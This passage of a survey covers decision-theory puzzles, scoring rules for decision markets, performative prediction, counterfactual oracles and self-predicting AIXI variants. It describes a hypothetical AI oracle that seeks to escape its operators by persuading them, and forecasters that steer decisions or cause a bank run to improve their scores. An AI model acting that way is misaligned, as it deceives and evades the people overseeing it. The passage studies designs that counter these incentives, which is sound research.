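The simplest agent of this type uses the market's prices to estimate its utility given each action, then takes the best one. It can fail the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that this happens because the agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose a rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The price of that action falls, so the agent takes the $5, and the bet is called off because its condition wasn't met. The trader gets its stake back and can repeat the bet in every later round.

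Occasional exploration would settle some of these bets and cost the trader money, but it also exposes the agent to a troll that punishes exploration. Demski claims, without giving the derivation, that an exploring logical-inductor agent could cross the bridge safely for a long time, receiving 10 each time, and then stop for good once it finds the Löbian proof. A reader objected that an agent with a limited proof search might not find the proof in time, and that Löb's theorem concerns everything PA can prove, not just what a limited search can find. Demski answered that a version of the theorem covers bounded searches, though it needs further assumptions.

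Asymptotic decision theory tries to manage without exploration. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent has a finite list of *embedders*, which are candidate models of the world that take the agent's behaviour as input and return a payoff. In each round it does three things:

1. It discards the embedders that wrongly predict the payoff of its actual behaviour.
2. Of those that remain, it selects the one with the highest achievable payoff.
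3. It takes the best action according to that embedder.

Suppose one embedder predicts that taking the $10 bill will yield $10 and another predicts that it will yield nothing, while both predict $5 for taking the $5 bill. As long as the agent takes the $5, both predict correctly. The agent then selects the more optimistic embedder, takes the $10 and finds that the prediction was right. If an embedder predicts too high a payoff, the agent tries it, gets less than predicted and eventually discards it.

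Optimism is safe only if the list of embedders is finite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and an infinite list includes one embedder that predicts one shock and then rewards forever, another that predicts two shocks first, and so on. After any number of shocks, some embedder still predicts that the next press will begin the rewards, so the agent keeps pressing.

Even with a finite list, an adversary can exploit an agent that plugs actions into a model of the world. Suppose a predictor foresees which of two boxes this kind of agent will choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny and is itself worth $10. The agent takes the shiny box about half the time and averages around $5, although a fixed choice of either box would have averaged about $500. The agent can check afterwards that the other box contained the money, so it never learns to value its actions correctly.

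*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves that, under extra conditions, the agent's average shortfall compared with acting optimally in the true embedder shrinks to zero. One condition is that, in the true embedder, plugging in an action gives about the same result as conditioning on it, as happens when EDT and CDT agree. Demski commented that he knew of no case where the improved theory does better than the ordinary logical-inductor agent, which can do badly when the world reacts to the agent's randomisation, as in Troll Bridge.

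### A different action means different source code

In 2020, Taylor questioned the assumption that an agent should imagine its own program returning a different output. Suppose a robot learns its source code and then takes $5 instead of $10. Later it runs the code and confirms that the code takes the $5 in that situation. A world in which the same code takes the $10 is logically impossible, so reasoning about it eventually leads to a contradiction.

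Taylor described two ways to do without such worlds. One, *counterfactual nonrealism*, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Before deciding, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can still ask what follows if it takes each action. Once it knows, these conditionals become trivially true and useless. Modal UDT works roughly like this. Taylor accepted that such agents probably need the chicken rule and therefore have trouble with Troll Bridge. She also disliked the resulting relativism, because two agents with different knowledge can't easily judge each other's choices.

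Taylor preferred *policy-dependent source code*, in which an agent that had acted differently would have had a different program. In the five-and-ten problem, the robot may prove that its program takes the $5. That proof doesn't apply to a robot with a different program, so it can't make the $10 look worthless, and the robot doesn't need the chicken rule. In the Troll Bridge problem, the outcome depends on which other program the robot imagines. Taylor noted that many ways of changing a program, such as adding a special exception for this one decision, are stupid, and a troll could punish them.

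Demski objected that the imagined worlds could be very different from the real one. Suppose an agent has chosen between two paths many times, and the left path has always yielded 10 and the right path 5. A world in which its program goes right despite this experience may be a strange one where the right path is more likely to yield 100. The agent would then go right because of what that path yields in a world it isn't in.

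He added an example of how this could prevent learning. In it, some programs go right on a given round if they have done so in at most a tenth of the rounds so far, and some of the worlds containing these programs are unusually rewarding. Whenever the agent had gone left about 90% of the time, going right would start to look attractive again. He admitted that this outcome was "far from obvious".

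Taylor replied that the alternative, the logical counterfactual, is stranger still. If an agent that is supposed to maximise a certain utility goes right when left is plainly better, one can suppose that its program does maximise that utility and somehow returns "right", or that it maximises something else or nothing. The first supposition is the logical counterfactual, and she found it the hardest to imagine. She acknowledged that the others might be problematically strange, that it is often unclear which program to imagine, and that she had no complete theory. Demski then found the idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail on his example.

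COEDT avoids this dispute. In a nearby COD, the agent has the same program but takes a different action because the oracle answers differently. This involves no contradiction, since the program's output depends on the oracle. However, the oracle itself behaves strangely there, and the troll can detect this with a test query.

### Separating the conditional from the proof

Demski himself proposed treating conditional probability as basic and rejecting the ratio formula. He suggested this in his discussion with Taylor and developed it in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). By then he thought that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise it would accept some series of bets that was certain to lose it money. That favours EDT, but EDT fails on Troll Bridge. He therefore proposed that the agent compute the two expectations separately,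 so that they agree in real situations but can differ in hypothetical ones.

Suppose the agent acts on a separate counterfactual value for crossing, and this value is 10. The Löbian argument requires that if the agent had proved that crossing is disastrous, it would cross only for a dumb reason. But this agent would still cross because of the value 10, which isn't a dumb reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. Löb's theorem then doesn't apply, and the argument doesn't prove that crossing is disastrous. The conditional expectation can therefore also be 10, so there need be no difference between the two values for anyone to exploit.

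The troll could instead punish any agent that would act on a value different from its conditional expectation. Demski considers this a different problem, because the troll would then punish everyone who departs from EDT, and EDT agents don't cross either. No agent could then cross safely, so none could be blamed for wading.

The remaining problem was to find values that come to match the conditional expectations through experience. Demski considered bets on the result of crossing that the market refunds if the agent wades instead. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof that crossing leads to disaster makes a bet on a safe crossing worthless. He wanted bets whose prices would follow the results of actual crossings and could withstand such a proof.

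Philosophers who reject the ratio formula as a definition still accept it when the condition has positive probability, but Demski would give it up even there. He expected his agent to need the chicken rule as well, since refunded bets give no useful information about an action of probability zero. He thought the rule would do no harm if the agent could also cross for a good reason, but he had not yet constructed such an agent.

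## Predictions that change what they predict, 2010–2025

A conditional oracle is correct by definition. A consultant, a betting market or a trained program is not, so it needs an incentive to be accurate, usually a greater reward for more accurate forecasts. Designing that incentive is harder for an *embedded predictor*, one that is part of the world it predicts. When a decision-maker acts on its forecasts, nobody finds out what the rejected actions would have led to, and announcing a forecast can change the outcome. Economists and computer scientists have studied both difficulties since about 2010, largely without conditional oracles in mind.

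### Paying for honest forecasts

A *scoring rule* determines a forecaster's payment from the probability it reported and the outcome that followed. The rule is *strictly proper* if reporting exactly what it believes gives the forecaster a higher expected payment than any other report. Squared error is a simple example. A forecaster who reports probability *p* loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected loss is

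q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the event's unpredictability, which is largest for a coin flip and zero for a certainty. The second is the forecast's inaccuracy, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. An ordinary forecaster can't change the first term, so it does best by reducing the second to zero. This assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

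An embedded predictor may be able to lower the first term by steering the decision-maker towards an action with a more predictable result, or by giving a prediction that makes the event more predictable.

### The forecast that nobody checks

In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*. Traders forecast the results of each available action, the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the other actions. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying.

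Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example with a single expert. One action succeeds with probability 50% and another with probability 25%. The decision-maker wants success and takes whichever action looks better. The expert knows both probabilities and receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is another strictly proper rule. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expert's expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the expert instead claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score is

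0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The expert benefits from the lie because a 25% chance is easier to forecast well than a coin flip. The lie can't be refuted because nobody takes the first action. The expert told the truth about the second action, so its forecasts look perfectly accurate to anyone who checks them.

A five-and-ten agent would have the same trouble with such an expert. A forecast that the $5 bill pays $5 and the $10 bill pays nothing gets a perfect score once the agent has taken the $5. Lying doesn't change the expert's score in this case because both payoffs are certain, but it can raise the score when outcomes are uncertain.

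Othman and Sandholm proved that when a decision-maker always takes the best-looking action, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the expert both reveals which action is best and forecasts its outcome honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so whoever writes it doesn't have to say which outcomes are desirable.

Traders in a market have a further motive to misreport, because the market pays them for improving on the current forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader reports both figures honestly, the manager hires B, whose forecast needed no correction, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader raises A's forecast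 to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the trader is paid for improving A's forecast, regardless of how good an employee A is.

### Taking every action now and then

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to choose at random, with every action having some positive probability, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Let *d* be the probability of taking a given action, and *s* the expected score of its forecast under some strictly proper rule. That action contributes

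d × (s / d) = s

to the expert's expected payment. The probability cancels, so the expert expects the same total as if someone tried every action and scored every forecast. It gains nothing by changing which action the decision-maker is likely to take. If an action has probability 0.01, its score is multiplied by 100 on the rare occasions when the decision-maker takes it.

In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market estimates are a 2/3 chance that solar would make a profit and a 2/5 chance that wind would. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3. Under Hanson's rules with a quadratic score, an honest report leads the company to choose wind and earns the trader nothing. If the trader instead claims that wind can't make a profit,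 the company chooses solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9.

Suppose the company instead takes the better-looking option with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, and divides each score by the probability of the option it took. An honest trader now expects 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9 from the solar forecast and nothing from wind. A trader who lies about wind still expects 2/9 from solar, but loses an expected 0.01 × 100 × 0.32 = 0.32 on wind. The lying trader therefore expects a total loss of about 0.10, while the honest trader expects a gain of 0.22.

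This works for a trader who cares only about the average payment. The honest trader's average of 2/9 comes from a bet that pays nothing 99 times in 100 and otherwise wins or loses about 67. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the company's largest possible payment grows without limit. A company with a fixed budget can find the minimum probability for each action by dividing that action's worst-case payment, before any multiplication, by the budget. With a worst case of 2/3 and a budget of 20, the action needs a probability of at least 1/30. The company can give the remaining probability to its preferred action.

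A scoring rule can be strictly proper only if the decision-maker has some chance of taking each action. If it never takes some action, then two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report, so the same reports are best for both. Strict properness requires each expert's own belief to be its uniquely best report, which is impossible here because their beliefs differ.

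Chen and colleagues call the required behaviour a "completely mixed strategy", and it serves much the same purpose as the fully mixed CODs in Taylor's definition. But Taylor can let the small probabilities go to zero because her oracle's answers don't depend on payment. With a paid expert, the incentive is equally strong at every positive probability and disappears at exactly zero, so the decision-maker has to keep the probabilities positive.

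The decision-maker has one advantage over Taylor's construction because it can randomize its own choice of action. If the randomization is independent of everything else, a rare action isn't tied to special circumstances, so its results are typical of that action, unlike in Taylor's counterexample with three actions.

The practical obstacle is that the decision-maker must commit to choosing at random. The manager in the first example would sometimes have to hire the developer they think is slower, and Chen and colleagues admit that this "is simply not credible behavior". The 2014 paper relaxes the requirement slightly by letting the decision-maker keep the probabilities private until after the predictions are made, as long as the experts believe that every action has some chance of being chosen and that their scores will be adjusted to match the probabilities.

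Artificial agents may be able to keep the commitment more easily. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated programs that each held part of the information relevant to a repeated choice. The programs received strictly proper decision scores for their reports and learned from these scores how to solve the problem together.

### Giving the adviser a share

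A decision-maker who does not randomise can still get honest advice, but about fewer things. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, when the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. They prove that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and about that action's expected utility, but about nothing else in the forecast. If the rule also rewarded the expert for forecasting the variance or the probability of a particular outcome accurately, for example, the expert would sometimes score higher by recommending a worse action.

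Their example of what goes wrong applies an ordinary quadratic score to the forecast. The best action leads to one of *m* equally likely outcomes, and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast scores 1/*m* on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, the expert expects ten times the score for recommending the bad action.

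The rules that do work amount to selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. In a simple version for projects with positive expected utility, the expert recommends an action and reports its expected utility *m*. When the project yields utility *y*, the expert receives

m × y − m² / 2

It is as if the expert had bought *m* shares that each pay *y*, at a price that rises with every share bought. If the true expected utility is *μ*, the expert does best by reporting *m* = *μ*, and expects to earn *μ*²/2. This increases with *μ*, so the expert also wants to recommend the action with the highest expected utility. If profit is worth 1 and loss is worth 0, the trader in the energy example expects 0.08 from recommending wind and about 0.056 from recommending solar, so it recommends wind, which it believes is the better investment.

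When a COEDT agent chooses between two actions, it asks its oracle only which is better, so a shareholding adviser could give it that answer. In the five-and-ten problem, such an adviser would recommend the $10 bill, and nobody would have to pay for an accurate forecast about the $5. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none may sell shares short, because a short seller profits when the project goes badly.

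Paying a forecaster with a share in the project requires someone to measure how good the outcome was. Hudson objects that people often can't specify their utility function, and that the outcome itself may change what the decision-maker wants or whether it reports honestly. The forecast probabilities may also be valuable in themselves, and a share doesn't reward the forecaster for providing them.

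Some decisions avoid this difficulty because the outcome shows how good every action would have been. For example, whether it rains settles whether carrying an umbrella was right, even if nobody carried one. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring advice in such cases by the value of the recommended action given the outcome, even if the decision-maker ignores the recommendation. When the outcome does depend on the action, it treats the known remedies as interchangeable parts. These include randomising, compensating the expert for its own stake in the decision, scoring it on something observed before the decision, and making experts compete.

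### A forecast that moves the event

The other difficulty is that a forecast can change what it predicts, even when there is only one forecast to check. A published forecast of inflation affects what consumers buy, and therefore inflation. Perdomo and colleagues called this *performative prediction* in 2020.

Suppose that a reported probability *p* makes an event happen with probability

q = 0.3 + 0.6p

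The only report that comes true is 0.75, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. It is a fixed point, like the self-predictions of agents that use reflective oracles. But a forecaster who wants to minimise its squared error won't report it:

| Report *p* | True probability *q* | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
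| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.1344 | 0.0036 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Substituting for *q* reduces the expected loss to 0.3 − 0.2p², which falls as the report rises. The forecaster therefore reports that the event is certain, although its true chance is then 90%. The inaccuracy adds 0.01 to the expected loss, but the report makes the event much easier to predict.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation of this kind, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it. Chan assumed that forecasts influence events in particular ways. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) allowed any relation between the report and the event's probability, and its results were less encouraging.

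They prove that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point short of certainty, there is a world in which that is the only fixed point and yet some other report scores better. This holds even when a change in the report always produces a smaller change in the probability. Such worlds are not unusual. If the relation between report and probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that the best report short of certainty is a fixed point.

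Squared error shows why. Let *α* be the amount by which the true probability rises per unit increase in the report, which is 0.6 in the example. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, it satisfies

p − q = α(p − 1/2)

The best report equals the true probability only if the forecaster has no influence or the fixed point is 1/2. Weaker influence makes the error smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If q = 0.6 + 0.2p, the fixed point is still 0.75, but the best report is about 0.833, which makes the true probability about 0.767.

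Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with the influence of each forecast drawn at random. Of 1,000 generated cases, 948 finished within the time limit. On average, the best-scoring report lay 0.100 from the true distribution and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between the lists of probabilities. The simulations were small and used linear relations, so these figures give only a first idea of how large such errors might be in practice.

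### Making the fixed point pay

For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the best report as close to the true probability as desired, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Squared error penalizes a small mistake equally at every probability. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalty for a small mistake grows exponentially with the reported probability *p*, in proportion to e^(Kp) for some constant *K*. The best report then exceeds the true probability by α/K. In the example with α = 0.6, setting *K* to 30 gives a best report of 0.8 and a true probability of 0.78. Doubling *K* to 60 gives 0.775 and 0.765.

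The stakes become very uneven. With *K* at 30, the penalty for a small mistake is about 150 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2, and with *K* at 60 it is about 22,000 times as large. A human expert would have to be paid a fortune for accuracy near 2/3 and pennies for accuracy near 1/2, and a program trained on such scores might barely learn to forecast probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such small errors has stakes that vary exponentially.

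With three or more outcomes, uneven stakes are still not enough. If the scoring rule's designer knows only how strong the forecaster's influence may be, every proper rule permits some error. When the influence is weak, this unavoidable error is at least proportional to it.

Rewarding fixed points also leaves open which one the forecaster will choose. In the paper's example, a newspaper uses a program to predict whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the probability of a run that results from publishing them. Under the exponential rule, the program scores best near 90%, so it would help to cause the run. A mirror-image rule favours 10%. Reflective oracles and CODs also leave this choice open, but a forecaster rewarded for its score has an incentive to prefer one fixed point.

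One way to remove this motive is to stop the forecaster from taking its own influence into account. In *repeated risk minimisation*, each new forecast is the best one for the probabilities that the previous forecast produced. In the 0.3 + 0.6p example, a first report of 0.5 is followed by 0.6, 0.66 and 0.696, and the reports approach 0.75. In the bank example, a first report below 60% leads towards 10% and one above 60% leads towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think a predictor trained this way could be safer, because it reports honestly and the fixed point it reaches depends on where it started rather than on which one scores best. Prediction markets come close to a fixed point for a similar reason when no single trader can move the price much.

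### Answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to ask what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions, and its answers are not guaranteed to be correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants above all to escape its operators' control, and knows at least one answer that would persuade them to release it.

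The operators ask about some quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months' time. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. What happens next depends on whether there was an erasure:

1. If there was, an automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule. Nobody ever reads the answer.
2. If there wasn't, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer.

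The oracle can earn a reward only if its answer is erased, so it does best by reporting the expected value of *F* given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer can't affect *F*, and the oracle faces an ordinary forecasting problem. If the answer isn't erased, the oracle receives a reward of zero before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by writing a persuasive message.

The conditional probability is well defined because erasures actually happen. As with the randomising decision-maker, the designers bring about this rare condition by chance, so its rarity carries no information about anything else. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model world that the system uses for planning, so the operators never have to discard an answer. However, the method then depends entirely on that model, as it does for the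 causal agent whose designers must supply W(a).

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the original idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the public saw it, a company's profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from trials in which its prediction was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero on those trials, but not on the trials in which people read the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise earn 6 earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle's training does not reward it for giving that answer.

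People who ask about future dangers need a forecast of what would happen without the warning, because they want to act on it and prevent what it describes. But an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn needs a forecast that accounts for its own effect on those earnings.

The design also depends on what happens during erasures. The automatic system must be able to determine the right answer and resist manipulation. If operators ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be willing to give the treatment when an erasure occurs, or there will be no result to score. The oracle therefore doesn't solve the first problem, that nobody can check a forecast about an action without taking it. The operators also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this, and its answer would then describe a world in which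 people read the second oracle's answer.

The same paper suggests a way to ask about actions directly, using an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. To find a promising research project, the operators could fund both the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This tests the recommendation against a real alternative, but it requires funding two projects.

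### Predictors in competition

Hudson returns to forecasts about several actions and overcomes Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result by using at least two predictors. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. An easily predictable action raises every predictor's score equally, so none of them benefits. A predictor can gain only by forecasting the outcome of the action the decision-maker takes more accurately than its rivals.

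The decision-maker also needs a suitable way to combine conflicting forecasts. Hudson's main theorem uses an optimistic rule, under which the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. In the earlier example, where the actions succeed 50% and 25% of the time, suppose both predictors claim the first action succeeds only 20% of the time. The decision-maker takes the second action, and both predictors receive zero. If one predictor instead reported the true 50%, the decision-maker would take the first action, and that predictor would expect to gain about 0.22 at the other's expense. If both predictors exaggerate the second action's chances so that the decision-maker takes it, one of them can gain by forecasting it accurately.

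Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes its most preferred action and all predictors forecast that action honestly. The decision-maker doesn't have to randomise or state its utility function. It also learns the full range of outcomes to expect from the chosen action, which isn't guaranteed with shares in the project. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that does this must be zero-sum.

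Forecasts about untaken actions can still be wrong in equilibrium, but no error makes a worse action look better than the best one. If one did, the optimistic decision-maker would take the worse action, and a rival predictor would gain by forecasting its outcome more accurately. The remaining errors don't lead to a worse choice. The harmful error in the five-and-ten problem can't persist, because if both predictors said that the $10 bill was worthless, either could gain by correcting the forecast.

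Hudson offers two ways to get honest forecasts about untaken actions too. In the first, the decision-maker takes an action on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. In theory this makes them honest about everything, but the slightest noise in their reports leads the decision-maker to act on a random disagreement. In the second, the decision-maker randomises among some of the actions. Chen and colleagues' remedy requires a positive probability for every action, but here the decision-maker can restrict itself to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, so it never has to risk a catastrophic one.

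The list of actions has to be detailed enough, because if someone choosing a restaurant asks only about restaurants, a predictor can still influence which meal they order there. More detail makes the list very long, but the decision-maker can narrow it by repeatedly asking which half to choose from, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions.

These results assume that all predictors know the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. The first assumption is strong, since people usually consult several experts for their different knowledge. It is more plausible when both predictors are copies of one program, as in Hudson's test of the idea.

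The test used an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Hudson trained models to forecast outcomes and let the training account for how a forecast would change the decision. Models with an ordinary objective became very accurate about the action the decision-maker took, because their forecasts steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, accuracy and utility both kept rising.

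In a second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to manipulate. One method used competing forecasts from the same model, with different parts randomly switched off so that the forecasts disagreed somewhat. This reduced manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on decisions, which is mild evidence that the method still works when predictors disagree somewhat. The decision-maker in these experiments chose at random, with better-looking actions more likely, so the experiments did not test the theorem about a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking action.

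## Learning agents that predict their own actions, 2015–2026

A COEDT agent knows its world's program and needs the oracle only to work out what that program implies. An agent without this knowledge must learn from experience what its world is like and, if it is part of that world, what it will do. Researchers have studied this case mainly by modifying AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Several of the resulting agents predict their own actions, so they too must evaluate actions they expect not to take.

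### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over every program that might be producing it. A program whose shortest description takes K bits starts with a weight of about 2^−K, so simpler programs count for more. After each symbol, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the programs that predicted it.

The hypotheses are the distributions for which an ordinary program can produce lower bounds that rise towards each probability. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the next symbol may add up to less than 1, because a program may stop or run forever without producing another symbol. If one of these hypotheses is true, the average's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

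AIXI applies the method to an agent that acts. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis is an environment that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. AIXI chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, using a weighted average over the environments.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses specifies what would follow each action, as W(a) does for the causal agent of 2015. AIXI therefore never divides by the probability of its own action, and an action it is certain not to take still has a value. But none of the hypotheses contains AIXI itself, because choosing the best plan is a harder computation than running any of the environments, and no program can approximate AIXI's choices from below. The hypotheses also exclude any world that contains a second AIXI agent, for the same reason, so AIXI's predictions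 are not guaranteed to become accurate in such a world.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as outside the world. They study the most direct way to place it inside the world. Others had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a more radical proposal in 2012, which treats the agent as only some of the bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

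### Predicting actions along with percepts

*Joint AIXI*, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies Solomonoff induction to all of it. Each hypothesis now predicts what the agent will do as well as what it will see. To value an action, the agent conditions on taking it. A hypothesis with initial weight *w* then has the weight

w × P(history and action, according to the hypothesis) / P(history and action, averaged over all hypotheses)

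When Joint AIXI conditions on an action, hypotheses that predicted the action well gain weight, so their predictions about the next percept count for more. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory (EDT) for sequences of decisions. The action's probability is never zero, because for any finite history there is a program that prints it. Joint AIXI therefore avoids the 0/0 that arises in the five-and-ten problem.

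A defined value can still be a bad one when the action has a tiny probability. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the bills on the table. Both agree that the $5 is real:

| Hypothesis | Initial weight | Predicted probability of taking the $10 | Weight given that the agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $10 is real | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.09 |
| The $10 is counterfeit | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.91 |

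The agent is 99% sure that the $10 bill is real, but it believes it is a thousand times more likely to take the bill if it is counterfeit. It therefore calculates that, if it takes the bill, the bill is probably counterfeit and worth about $0.90 on average, so it takes the $5. AIXI doesn't treat its own action as evidence and would value the same bill at $9.90.

If the choice repeats and the agent cares only about the current round, it learns from its mistake very slowly. Each time the agent takes the $5, the counterfeit hypothesis loses about 0.1% of its weight relative to the other. The agent takes the $5 about 2,300 times before it tries the $10.

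A COEDT agent can't make this mistake if it knows the world's program. The nearby CODs that determine the value of taking the $10 differ in the oracle's answers, but the world program pays the same amount for taking it in all of them.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that judges hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts. In the example, its weights stay at 0.99 and 0.01, and it takes the $10. Its hypotheses may still contain noncausal links between actions and percepts, so Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it gives some weight to both EDT and CDT but judges them by the standards of CDT. They also call joint AIXI's rule somewhat short-sighted because it conditions on past and present actions but not on those the agent intends to take later.

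### When the percept copies the action

If each action is a 0 or a 1 and each percept copies the action just taken, AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. One of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which has a fixed positive initial weight and gives probability 1 to every percept that occurs. The probability that AIXI's whole mixture gives to the sequence of percepts therefore never falls below that weight, so the mixture can't keep making bad predictions forever.

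Joint AIXI has no hypothesis that contains the copying rule alone. Each hypothesis must also predict the actions, and it loses weight whenever it predicts them badly. Using a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore and colleagues, Wyeth and Hutter show that some sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from learning the rule. The probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept repeatedly falls clearly below 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of percepts goes to zero.

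No program can generate such a sequence of actions, but the failure is still surprising because anyone watching would soon notice that each percept repeats the action. A simple repair for this case is to divide the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities, so that they add up to 1. If the correct percept has probability 0.6, the wrong one has 0.001, and the remaining 0.399 belongs to programs that produce nothing more, the correct percept's probability becomes 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998.

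With this *normalisation*, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment of AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. So the unnormalised agent loses probability to histories that stop, not to wrong percepts. Wyeth and Hutter think normalisation probably doesn't solve the problem in environments with randomness, but they leave the question open.

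They also leave open whether the failure matters for joint AIXI in practice. The agent lies outside its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about what it will do, so they allow any sequence of actions. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and it may never choose the ones that prevent it from learning.

### A class that contains its own best responses

A Bayesian learner's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give the true process a positive probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the idea in 1993 and proved that in repeated games, players whose beliefs about each other contain a grain of truth eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Such beliefs are hard to find when every player is learning.

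Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies that the other might be using. Player 1's best response to its beliefs may not be on player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps player 2's best response, which may then be missing from player 1's list. Adding that response can change player 1's best response again. The cycle ends only if the lists already contain each player's best response to its beliefs about the other. Lists containing only the strategies of a single Nash equilibrium meet this condition, but they leave the players nothing to learn. For larger lists, game theorists had found mostly impossibility results.

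Reflective oracles provide a large class of programs that contains a best response to the average of its members. A program that can query the oracle can estimate the behaviour of every other such program, average over all of them, and choose a best response to the average. A program that does this uses the same oracle, so it also belongs to the class. In 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used this to build a reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments that contain other reflective AIXI agents.

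In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the oracle's behaviour on each query. Nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has a randomised approximation that improves the longer it runs, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how reflective AIXI would handle an agent that improves its own program.

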